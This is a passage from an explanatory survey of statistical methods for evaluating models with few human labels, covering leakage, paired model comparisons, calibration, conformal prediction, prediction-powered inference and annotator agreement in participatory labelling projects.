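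In a second experiment, 10 of the 50 features carried a real signal. With nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with sample size, as expected, and levelled off near 77% at about 700 people. The faulty procedure often gave perfect accuracy with fewer than 60 people.

### Why smaller studies report higher accuracy

Published studies with fewer participants tend to report higher accuracy, even though a model trained on more people should be at least as accurate. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants, and the correlation between the logarithm of the sample size and the reported accuracy was −0.70. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021), in *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, found the same pattern in 51 classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease and other cognitive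 impairment from speech.

Many smaller studies had reported accuracy of 80% or more in detecting depression from brain scans. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, investigated by experiment why these figures were higher than those from larger samples. They used scans of 1,868 people, half of them with depression. A linear classifier trained on most of the scans was right about 61% of the time, and 49 teams in a contest on the same data reached between 60% and 65%.

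Flint and colleagues then changed the size of the training and test sets separately, with 1,000 random draws at each size. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy.

| What they varied | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, with one fixed classifier | 35–95% | 51–79% |
| Training set, with 300 test cases | 32–69% | 51–70% |

Small training sets sometimes produced a bad classifier, but never one that appeared to reach 80%. With a small test set, the same mediocre classifier could look nearly perfect or worse than guessing. It scored 70% or more in 30% of draws of 20 test cases and in 13% of draws of 100. A classifier with a true accuracy of 61% would score that high in only about 4% of draws of 100, so the 300 people from whom these test sets came were probably a little easier to classify than average.

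The errors went in both directions, so they cannot by themselves make a whole literature too optimistic, but selective publication can. Suppose many teams each test a classifier with a true accuracy of 61%, and journals publish only results that beat guessing at the usual 5% significance level (one-sided).

| Test cases | Correct answers needed | Studies that pass | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
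| 20 | 15 | 15% | 78% |
| 100 | 59 | 70% | 63% |
| 500 | 269 | Nearly all | 61% |

In this example, published accuracy is lower in larger studies, even though every team worked honestly and had an equally good classifier. The decline with study size would be steeper if teams reported only the best of several analyses.

Another possible explanation, which Varoquaux notes, is that larger groups of patients are harder to keep uniform, and this could make the task itself harder. That cannot explain Flint and colleagues' result, because all their samples came from one pool of people. The correlations in the autism and speech studies probably reflect a mix of chance, selective publication, faulty validation and real differences between patients, but they don't show how much each contributes.

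Testing a model on a new group of people would expose most of these problems, but it is rare. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) reviewed 278 studies and found that only about 4% had tested on a truly independent group.

### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test items reaches the model during training. This happens when researchers choose features using all the data, including the test items. It also happens when related items, such as two photographs of the same patient's blood, end up in both the training and test sets. If all of a patient's cells carry the same label, a model can recognise the patient's staining and give the right answer without learning anything about the disease.

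Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, measured the effect on 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia. Albzour trained two classifiers on the frozen features of a pretrained network. When the images were split at random, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.920. When Albzour kept all of a person's cells on the same side of the split and changed nothing else, it fell to 0.880. The other classifier's AUROC fell by the same amount, 0.039.

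Albzour expects leakage to raise measured accuracy more for networks whose weights are all trained, since they can learn each patient's staining in greater detail, but did not test this. Several earlier papers split these images at random into training and test sets and reported accuracies of 90% to 98%. Albzour's best network averaged 82% on 28 new patients. The papers used different networks, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

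Splitting the data by patient did not remove all the optimism from cross-validation scores either. The classifier that scored 0.880 in cross-validation scored only 0.744 on the 28 new patients. Their images came from a separate release of the dataset and may have differed from the original images, and with 28 patients, chance could explain part of the drop.

A larger test set does not help with this problem, just as it does not help when a model has memorised test items. The remedy is to split the data first, keep related items in the same part, and fit every later step, including rescaling the inputs, on the training part alone.

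### Comparing two models on the same items

A team often needs to know which of two models is better more than it needs either model's exact accuracy. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 test items right and model B gets 74. Their separate Wilson intervals, 71–87% and 65–82%, overlap heavily, but comparing the intervals wastes information because both models answered the same items. Only the items that exactly one model got right help show which model is better.

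If the two models are equally good, each of those items is as likely to favour A as B. On that assumption, McNemar's exact test computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The table shows three ways A could have led by the same six points.

| Only A right | Only B right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.39 |

The same lead in accuracy is fairly good evidence that one model is better if the two otherwise agree, but almost no evidence if they often disagree. If they disagree on five or fewer items, a two-sided exact McNemar test cannot reach the 5% level, even if all of those items favour the same model. Reporting how many items each model alone got right is easy and lets readers run the test themselves.

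Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers included a significance test. The median lead in accuracy was one percentage point, and the median test set had 500 images. From each paper's figures, the researchers estimated the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the 43 classification papers that gave enough information, and above 30% in 58%.

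The papers did not report how often the two models were right on the same images, so Christodoulou and colleagues assumed a typical share of 67%, taken from other models and tasks. For accuracies of 80% and 79% on 500 images, their formula gives a probability of about 33% at that share, but about 10% if both models are right on 78% of the images. The researchers also tried higher and lower shares and reached the same overall conclusion. They estimate that showing a one-point gain takes at least 4,000 images, eight times the usual 500, so a project with a few hundred labels cannot realistically show one.

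Even 1,867 cell images were too few to firmly establish a small lead in Albzour's comparison of two networks. One network was right on 131 images that the other got wrong, and the reverse was true of 101. The lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.057. The evidence is weaker still because many of the images came from the same few patients.

McNemar's test compares two finished models. A comparison of two training methods must also allow for variation between runs, and pairing helps there too. If both methods train and test on the same splits, a difficult split lowers both scores, so much of that variation cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance.

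Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes training both methods with the same seeds and applying a sign-flip test to the differences in score. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the test tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. In Du's experiments with three seeds, no gain was significant under this test, even where an ordinary t-test gave a p-value of 0.003. Three differences have only eight combinations of signs, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/8, or 0.25, however large the gain. Du suggests that the procedure becomes useful from about five seeds, but significance at the 5% level takes at least six, because the smallest possible p-value with five is 0.0625.

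Differences from overlapping splits are not independent, so they need the same correction as the error bars above. Repeated splitting can still help in choosing between two methods, even when it doesn't prove that one is better. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, 20 splits put two methods in the right order more often than one split did. However, significance tests on a single cross-validation run detected the same differences far less often, and more splits did not change this.

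The right ranking of two models also depends on what the team wants to know. On one collection of customer reviews, with 3,000 training examples, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on about three quarters of single splits. It occasionally failed badly, though, so BERT had the slightly higher average and ranked first in 56% of the comparisons that averaged 20 splits. A team that will train once and check the result before using it might prefer XLM-RoBERTa, while one that retrains regularly without checking would be safer with BERT.

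## What can a few human labels establish about a model's confidence and its errors?

A few dozen human labels can reveal gross overconfidence in a model and help correct much of it. A few hundred can correct a total computed from thousands of machine-generated labels. Both uses require labels that were not used in training.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation sorts the test items into bins by the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. Within each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring the sign. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items:

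ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where n_b is the number of items in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 items an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, a gap of 0.1. It gives the other 40 items a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right, a gap of 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

Because the formula ignores whether each bin's gap is positive or negative, chance deviations in different bins cannot cancel, and they push the ECE up. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might have a confidence of about 0.8 on each of 50 items, split into ten bins of five. On average it gets four right per bin, but it gets exactly four only 41% of the time, and getting three or five right makes a gap of 0.2. The average gap is 0.13, which a team could easily mistake for serious miscalibration. The normal approximation √(2p(1 − p)/(πm)), where p is the model's accuracy and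 m is the number of items per bin, gives 0.14. With 1,000 items in ten bins of 100, the same model would have an ECE of about 0.03.

Using fewer bins reduces the inflation, but overconfidence on some items can then cancel out underconfidence on others in the same bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of items.

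A team can find out how much of a model's ECE is due to chance by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) does this for Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. It uses 1,065 synthetic items, written and labelled by a language model, and groups them by question type. The last column gives the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would exceed in only 5% of simulations.

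| Type of question | Items | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.633 | 0.687 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Choice of 11 or more | 270 | 0.947 | 0.722 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Score on a scale | 89 | 0.667 | 0.584 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.843 | 0.960 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

An ECE of 0.154 on 25 items is weaker evidence of a fault than 0.054 on 681. But the overconfidence on long lists of options is too large to be due to chance, and 50 labels would have been enough to find it, since Laya would have got about 36 right while its confidence implied 47. The ECE on all items was only 0.073 because overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another partly cancelled.

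ECE also ignores every probability except the highest. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that this makes it poorly suited to tasks where people disagree about the right label.

### Repairing a model's confidence

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidence using labelled items that the model has not trained on. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which Bornschein and colleagues used to recalibrate their networks. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.81 and 0.19. The program chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on the labelled items. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

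Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces a confidence c with

1 / (1 + e^(−(a × log(c/(1 − c)) + b))).

For Laya's long lists of options, Khan and Misri fitted a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, which lowers a confidence of 0.999 to about 0.78 and a confidence of 0.9 to about 0.52.

Isotonic regression maps confidence to accuracy with a step function that never decreases. It sorts the items by confidence and merges neighboring groups whenever the more confident one has lower accuracy, until no such pairs remain. It then replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group. If ten items at 0.7 are 80% right and ten at 0.8 are 60% right, all twenty get 0.7. Histogram binning is cruder because it replaces each confidence with the accuracy of a fixed bin.

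More flexible calibration methods need more labels. Khan and Misri limited the number of labels per question type and recorded how many each method needed to bring the average expected calibration error (ECE) across the four types below 65% of its original value of 0.143.

| Method | Numbers it fits | Labels per type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 20 |
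| Histogram binning | up to 8 | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | one per step | 80 |

Temperature scaling reached 0.089 with 10 labels per type and improved only to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels and reached 0.046 with 320. These label counts are upper limits, because only the largest group had 320 items for fitting and the smallest had about 20. The items were also synthetic, so the ranking of the methods is more likely to carry over to other projects than the exact numbers.

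Fitting one temperature for all the questions raised the overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.073 to 0.173, because the short lists needed sharper probabilities (T = 0.75) and the long lists much flatter ones (T = 4.20). A team with 100 labels should therefore first check whether its model is overconfident on some kinds of item and underconfident on others.

The labels used to fit a recalibration method cannot also be used to evaluate it. Isotonic regression had an ECE of zero on the items it was fitted to and 0.108 on others. Khan and Misri therefore used cross-fitting, which applies each fitted method only to items held out from its fit, as in five-fold cross-validation. Their cross-fitted estimates were still somewhat optimistic. After temperature scaling, the average ECE was 0.073 under cross-fitting but 0.099 when they held out a whole collection of items at a time, which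 is closer to testing on new material.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives each item a set of possible answers, and these sets contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, however good or bad the model's probabilities are. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction, the most widely used version.

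The team sets aside n labelled items, the calibration set, and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct category. The team also chooses α, the share of prediction sets it will allow to omit the correct category. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new item, the prediction set contains every category to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

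With 50 calibration items and α = 0.1, k is 46. If the 46th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every category with a probability of 0.15 or more. If the model assigns a comment probabilities of 0.95 for "harmless" and 0.05 for "hostile", the set contains only "harmless". If the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, the set contains both categories, and a person can decide.

The guarantee assumes that the new item comes from the same source as the calibration items. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all n + 1 scores are sorted. The set contains the right answer when the new score is no higher than the k-th smallest of the others, which has a probability of at least k/(n + 1). We chose k so that k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α, and here it is 46/51, or 90.2%.

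The argument holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets that are of little use. With fewer than nine calibration items, k is greater than n, so a 90% set has to include every category.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the team could have drawn, but the team has only one. Coverage (the share of new items whose prediction set contains the right answer) varies between calibration sets. If no two scores are equal, it follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of √(k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2))). The table gives the results for a target of 90%.

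| Calibration items | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | almost none |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration items for most purposes, which is more labels than many small projects have in total. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for small calibration sets, which raises the threshold until coverage is above a chosen minimum with, say, 95% confidence. For a team that will calibrate once and then use the model, this guarantee is more relevant than one about average coverage. For a minimum of 90% with 50 calibration items, the rule uses the 49th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 46th, which raises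 average coverage to 96%. The prediction sets become larger, and with fewer than 29 calibration items no calibration score is high enough.

### Where the guarantee does not reach

The guarantee is an average over all new items, so the error rate can be higher among those with a single answer. Suppose a model sorts comments into two categories with 90% coverage and returns both categories for 40% of them. Those answers always include the correct category, so all the errors fall among the other 60%. A team that automates the single-answer cases should therefore expect about 17% of them to be wrong, rather than 10%.

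Coverage can also differ widely between groups of people under the same guarantee. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a 90% target gave 99% coverage for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for those over 60, who were at the highest risk. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found too little coverage for melanoma and too much for ordinary moles. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports the same pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where too much coverage of the easy majority offsets too little coverage of high-risk patients, so the overall figure looks correct.

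One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. In the cardiovascular study this restored 90% coverage in every group, but the share of people over 60 whom the model had to refer to a doctor rose from 59% to 71%. Separate calibration also leaves fewer labels for each group. If 200 calibration items are split into four equal groups, each group has 50, and its coverage is again uncertain by about 4 points. Separate calibration can also make coverage less even. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), a single threshold gave twelve groups of survey respondents between 87% and 92% coverage, and separate thresholds widened the spread by raising coverage in some groups that already had enough. A project with few labels may do better to report each group's coverage, with its interval, than to calibrate every group separately.

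The argument about ranks also requires the calibration items and the new item to be exchangeable, which means equally likely to appear in any order. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that items sampled at random from a fixed collection are exchangeable. If the data change after calibration, the new items are no longer exchangeable with the calibration items, and coverage can fall. Suppose the sets cover 95% of neutral tweets and 80% of negative ones. If two thirds of the calibration tweets are neutral and the rest negative, overall coverage is 90%. If two thirds of the later tweets are negative, coverage falls to 85% with the same model.

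### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Teams often want a single figure, such as the share of articles that mention violence or a model's accuracy, and a language model can label every item cheaply. Averaging these machine labels gives a precise estimate that may be biased. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines them with a few human labels, whose average is unbiased but imprecise.

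Let Y be the human label of an item, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let f be the machine's label. The machine labels N items, and people label a separate random sample of n items from the same source, which the machine labels too. The estimate is

(average of f over the N items) + (average of Y − f over the n items).

The second term measures the machine's bias and removes it. On average, the f in the second term cancels the f in the first and leaves the average of Y, however poor the machine labels are. The two samples are independent, so the variances of the terms add:

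Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Suppose a model labels 52% of 10,000 articles "yes". People label 200 more, and the model labels "yes" 12 that people label "no", and "no" 6 that people label "yes". The correction is (6 − 12)/200, or −3 percentage points, so the estimated share of "yes" articles is 49%. If Y is the human label and f is the model's, Var(Y) and Var(f) are both about 0.25, and Var(Y − f) is about 0.09. The variance of the estimate is 0.25/10,000 + 0.09/200 = 0.000475, so its standard error (the typical error of the estimate) is 0.022. With the 200 human labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.25/200) = 0.035, and people would have to label about 526 articles to match prediction-powered inference (PPI).

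Nearly all the remaining error comes from the human sample, so ten times as many machine labels would barely help. A team can plan a study by solving the formula for n. Reaching a standard error of 0.02 would take 240 human labels with these machine labels and 625 without them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives similar formulas for planning significance tests.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can estimate a classifier's accuracy by combining human labels with a language model's judgments of whether the classifier's answers are correct. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, 100 human labels alone give a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. If the language model misjudges a tenth of the items, marking wrong answers correct as often as it marks correct answers wrong, and also judges 10,000 items without human labels, PPI reduces the standard error to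 3.2 points. This is a modest gain, equivalent to having about 157 human labels instead of 100.

PPI corrects the average but does not change the machine labels, so they are no safer to train on or to act on one at a time. Errors in the human labels also affect the corrected average.

### When machine labels add nothing

Plain PPI is no more precise than human labels alone once Var(Y − f) is as large as Var(Y). When yes and no are equally common, that happens when the machine disagrees with people on a quarter of the items. With more disagreement, the estimate is less precise than one from human labels alone.

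A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the machine labels by a weight λ, which the team estimates from the labelled items. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. With the best weight, n human labels are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels. In the example of the articles, ρ is 0.82 and the 200 labels are worth about 586. If ρ is zero, the best weight is zero and nothing is lost in theory.

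In practice the team has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data and a very large N, PPI++ then beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50. Estimating the weight on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half avoids bias, but raises these limits to 0.35 and 0.21. Most useful labelling models should exceed these limits, but a model that is nearly guessing will add error, and with 20 labels a team can hardly tell which kind it has.

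The human labels used for the correction also have to be ones the model wasn't fitted or tuned on. If a team adjusts its prompt until the model agrees with 200 labels and then uses the same 200 for the correction, the model's errors look smaller than they are. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) ran a simulation that used the same 200 labels to fit a predictor and to correct it, with 2,000 items in the larger sample. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, and cross-fitting raised this to 94%.

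### Tests with very few labels

Intervals can be too narrow even when the predictor is independent of the labels. Mani and colleagues drew samples of fewer than 50 labels from data on protein structure and used AlphaFold's predictions, whose correlation with the measurements was 0.81. When PPI++ estimated its weight on all the labels, it needed only about 10 labels to be more accurate than the labels alone. But with 20 labels, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Splitting the labels in two gave wider intervals that were about as reliable as those from the labels alone, but PPI++ then needed about 20 labels to improve accuracy.

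Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found similar limits in simulations of language models that grade answers. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels per condition to apply PPI and recommends at least 30. A squared correlation of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of human labels by about 1.6 on average. At 0.2 or below, PPI gave hardly any gain, and using human labels alone was better.

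Other estimates need far more labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared PPI with a related method, design-based supervised learning, on four collections of text. Both methods became unstable below 200 expert labels. The task was to estimate the five coefficients of a regression, which is harder than estimating one average, so the result does not contradict the lower limits above. Above 200 labels, both methods came closer to the result from labelling everything, on average, than expert labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than PPI, but it did worse than expert labels alone on one collection about misinformation, and the researchers could not explain why.

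Leaving machine labels uncorrected is riskier than correcting them with a few human labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), tests on uncorrected machine labels found effects that did not exist in 30% to 38% of cases, when the intended rate was 5%. One correction method brought this down to 5% with 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones, so adding machine labels can stop helping as the number of human labels grows.

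Machine labels still need the correction even when they agree closely with human labels. In one of Arawjo's simulations, agreement on yes-or-no labels was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but uncorrected tests still gave false findings about 37% of the time. A small bias in one direction matters more as the number of machine labels grows, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong answer.

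## How reliable are the labels that participatory annotation produces?

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct machine labels, so errors in the human labels carry over into its results. In participatory annotation, the people the data concern do the labelling, and they often notice things that a hired annotator would miss. They also tend to produce few labels, revise the categories as they go and disagree with one another.

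### Ten months of work on news about feminicide

Gao and colleagues set out to build a collection of news articles about feminicide, the killing of women because they are women. Annotators would mark harmful reporting practices, such as blaming the victim, and constructive ones, such as explaining the legal process. The collection might later help build a tool for journalists, though the researchers left open whether anyone should build one. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, including activists, journalists and researchers.

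The team drafted a first list of practices from published reporting guidelines, which sometimes conflict. For example, some news organisations name victims to honour them, while Korean media usually leave names out to protect the family's privacy. At an online workshop in December 2024, 50 people split into groups by language, read and labelled one to three articles each, and discussed the results. The participants proposed new categories, such as using the passive voice to excuse the killer, and persuaded the researchers to include the articles' images.

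The workshop also showed that one list would not work in every language. The English example "passionate outburst" became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase with a long history of excusing such killings. Participants disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of the crime. The researchers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 people, and English, with 14, in small groups sorted by country or region. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, reached a working agreement on the categories. The English speakers, who came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found this much harder. Gao and colleagues use the term "tactical consensus" for an agreement that people negotiate for one purpose in one context and that need not hold elsewhere.

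After the workshops, 28 people labelled articles on their own, between 1 and 60 each and 15.5 on average, for a total of about 434 readings. Across the two languages, that would cover 434 articles if each had one reader, or about 145 if each had three. The labelling form listed about 20 practices. A practice that occurs in 5% of 145 articles would appear in about seven of them, too few to train or test a classifier for it.

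This kind of work usually has few annotators because only people with relevant experience can do it, each article takes careful reading, and the material is distressing. Gao and colleagues let participants decide how much to label and paid them at least $40, with more for labelling five or more articles. The most active annotator supplied about 14% of the readings, so one person's habits can noticeably affect the whole collection.

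### Categories that change midway

One group discussed a Cuban article about a man who killed a young woman in a poor settlement with "several machete blows". A participant had marked the phrase as sensational. Others pointed out that naming the weapon also presents poor people as violent, while reports on killings among the rich are more dignified. The participant concluded that the category for "othering", or presenting a group as alien, should cover such details. Anyone who had labelled similar articles before then had used a narrower definition of othering.

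Labels made before and after such a change follow different definitions. Suppose annotators label 200 articles under a definition that covers 10% of them, then widen it to cover 20% and label 200 more. Under the new definition, 80 of the 400 articles belong to the category, but 20 of those 80 were labeled "no" in the first round. A model trained on all 400 would learn from the wrong label for a quarter of the positive cases, and all of these errors would involve the kind of case that came up in the discussion. Annotators can fix this by recording which version of the definition each label follows and rechecking the early articles for that category.

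The alternative is to settle the definitions first. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, hired two groups of four annotators in the United States to label online comments for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. The annotators helped rewrite the definitions during three training sessions, after which the wording stayed fixed. Weeks later they were still finding new difficulties in applying the definitions, so fixing the wording had not fully settled what they meant.

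Small changes in the question can also change the labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code that used the same description. They were less likely to say that it broke the code than that it matched the description. An annotator who marks an article as "victim-blaming" is likewise accusing a journalist, and may hesitate more than one who only notes that the article mentions the victim's drinking.

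### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who rarely use a category will agree on most articles even if they have quite different ideas of what it means. Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the share of items on which two annotators agree, p_o, with the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave out the same number of labels at random, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two people read 100 articles and each marks 10 as victim-blaming. They both mark the same 5, disagree about 10 and agree that the other 85 are not victim-blaming, so their raw agreement is 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of articles, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If each had marked half the articles, the same 90% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

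The lower figure is a fair measure of agreement on the rare category. Between them, the two annotators marked 15 articles and agreed on only 5 of those. Most of their 90% agreement comes from articles that neither of them marked.

Both figures are uncertain when there are few articles, and kappa is much more uncertain than the other. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the same pattern of answers.

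| Articles | Raw agreement of 90% | Kappa of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79–96% | 0.04–0.85 |
| 100 | 83–94% | 0.16–0.73 |
| 400 | 87–93% | 0.30–0.59 |

With 50 articles, a kappa of 0.44 could reflect anything from almost no shared understanding of the category to very good agreement. This range is wide because it depends mostly on the few articles that any annotator marked.

Krippendorff's alpha measures the same thing for any number of annotators and allows for items that some of them skipped, which suits a project whose members read anything from 1 to 60 articles. It is

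α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. In the example, two labels on the same article differ 10% of the time. Of the 200 labels, 20 are "yes" and 180 are "no", so two random ones differ 18.1% of the time, and alpha is 0.45. On a rating scale, alpha can also count a large difference more heavily than a small one.

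Kappa and alpha depend on how common a category is as well as on the annotators' skill. Suppose two people each mislabel a random 5% of articles. Their kappa is 0.81 for a category that applies to half the articles, 0.61 for one that applies to a tenth, and 0.25 for one that applies to a fiftieth. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues found that when a batch contained more toxic comments, reasoning and compassion became rare and alpha for both fell. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) lists this sensitivity among the standard criticisms of agreement statistics, along with the difficulty of comparing values between experiments. For each category, a project should therefore report kappa or alpha, raw agreement, and the number of items to which annotators applied it.

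Discussion between annotators seems to raise agreement. Across the five qualities that Schmer-Galunder and colleagues could compare, alpha averaged 0.52, against 0.27 in an earlier dataset that crowdworkers had labelled alone from written instructions. However, the new annotators had also passed an interview, received training and worked for ten weeks, and the two sets of comments may have contained the qualities at different rates. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gain came from discussion. Agreement may also have been higher because none of the new annotators described their politics as centrist or right of centre, and people with similar views agree more easily.

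Gao and colleagues report no agreement statistics, so the consistency of their labels is unknown. Two of their participants have proposed to study the disagreements.

### An annotator who disagrees with themselves

A simpler task shows how much labels can vary even when the task doesn't involve anyone's politics or experience. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) asked 22 people, nearly all of them paid students, to grade webcam pictures of Mount Fuji as "perfect", "clear", "cloudy", "obscured" or unusable. Each decision took three or four seconds, and one person could make about 440 in an hour, roughly as many as Gao and colleagues' 28 annotators made in total.

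One of the researchers had already graded 2,010 of the pictures, which the labelling program mixed in with the rest. The students chose the same grade as this reference annotator 49.1% of the time. When the researchers merged the four grades into two, counting "perfect" and "clear" as good and the others as poor, agreement rose to 90.2%. Merging categories can only raise raw agreement, but the disagreements were also concentrated between neighbouring grades. Students called 59% of the reference annotator's "cloudy" pictures "obscured". Among pairs of labellers who shared at least 30 pictures, the median kappa was 0.31.

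The reference annotator was not consistent either, and changed 54% of their own labels when regrading 232 pictures after three months. Some of these changes probably came from a change in the options, since the reference set had no "unusable" label. Only 161 of the pictures got one of the four grades both times. If the annotator called the other 71 unusable on regrading, about a third of the 161 changed grade. The annotator kept 89% of the 161 on the same side of the good–poor line, which is about as often as the students agreed with the annotator on that question.

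Careless students are therefore not the main explanation. The same person may grade a mountain half covered by cloud differently on different days, because it sits near a boundary between grades. A leaderboard did not improve agreement. In the closest comparison, students who could see one worked longer, a median of 118 minutes against 95, but matched the reference grade 50% of the time, against 51% for the others.

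Bible and colleagues then trained a pretrained image network on growing shares of the labels, with five runs at each size. They tested it on 3,720 other pictures from the same cameras, each graded by one person.

| Share of labels | Number | Accuracy on the four grades | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 703 | 61.2% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1,405 | 65.0% | 0.9 |
| 25% | 3,513 | 68.2% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 7,025 | 70.2% | 0.3 |
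| 100% | 14,049 | 71.0% | 0.2 |

Training on twenty times as many labels raised accuracy by about ten points, but the last doubling added less than one. Part of the remaining error comes from the test labels, because a network cannot reliably predict how one person will label a borderline picture. On the good–poor question, the network trained on all the labels was right 89.7% of the time, close to the rate at which people agreed.

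A project can check which categories annotators confuse with little effort, before it collects most of its labels. If two people label the same 100 items and keep confusing two categories, the team can merge the categories or rewrite the boundary between them. Merging can lose a useful distinction, though. A traveller may care whether a view is perfect or merely clear, and "sensational" and "othering" name different faults that a journalist would correct in different ways.

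### Mistakes or points of view?

Since at least the 1970s, statisticians have treated disagreement between annotators mainly as error. They assume that each item has one right label, that annotators sometimes miss it, and that combining their answers gets closer to it. The Mount Fuji study provides a good argument for this view. When someone grades the same picture differently after three months, the difference doesn't reflect a second opinion and isn't worth preserving.

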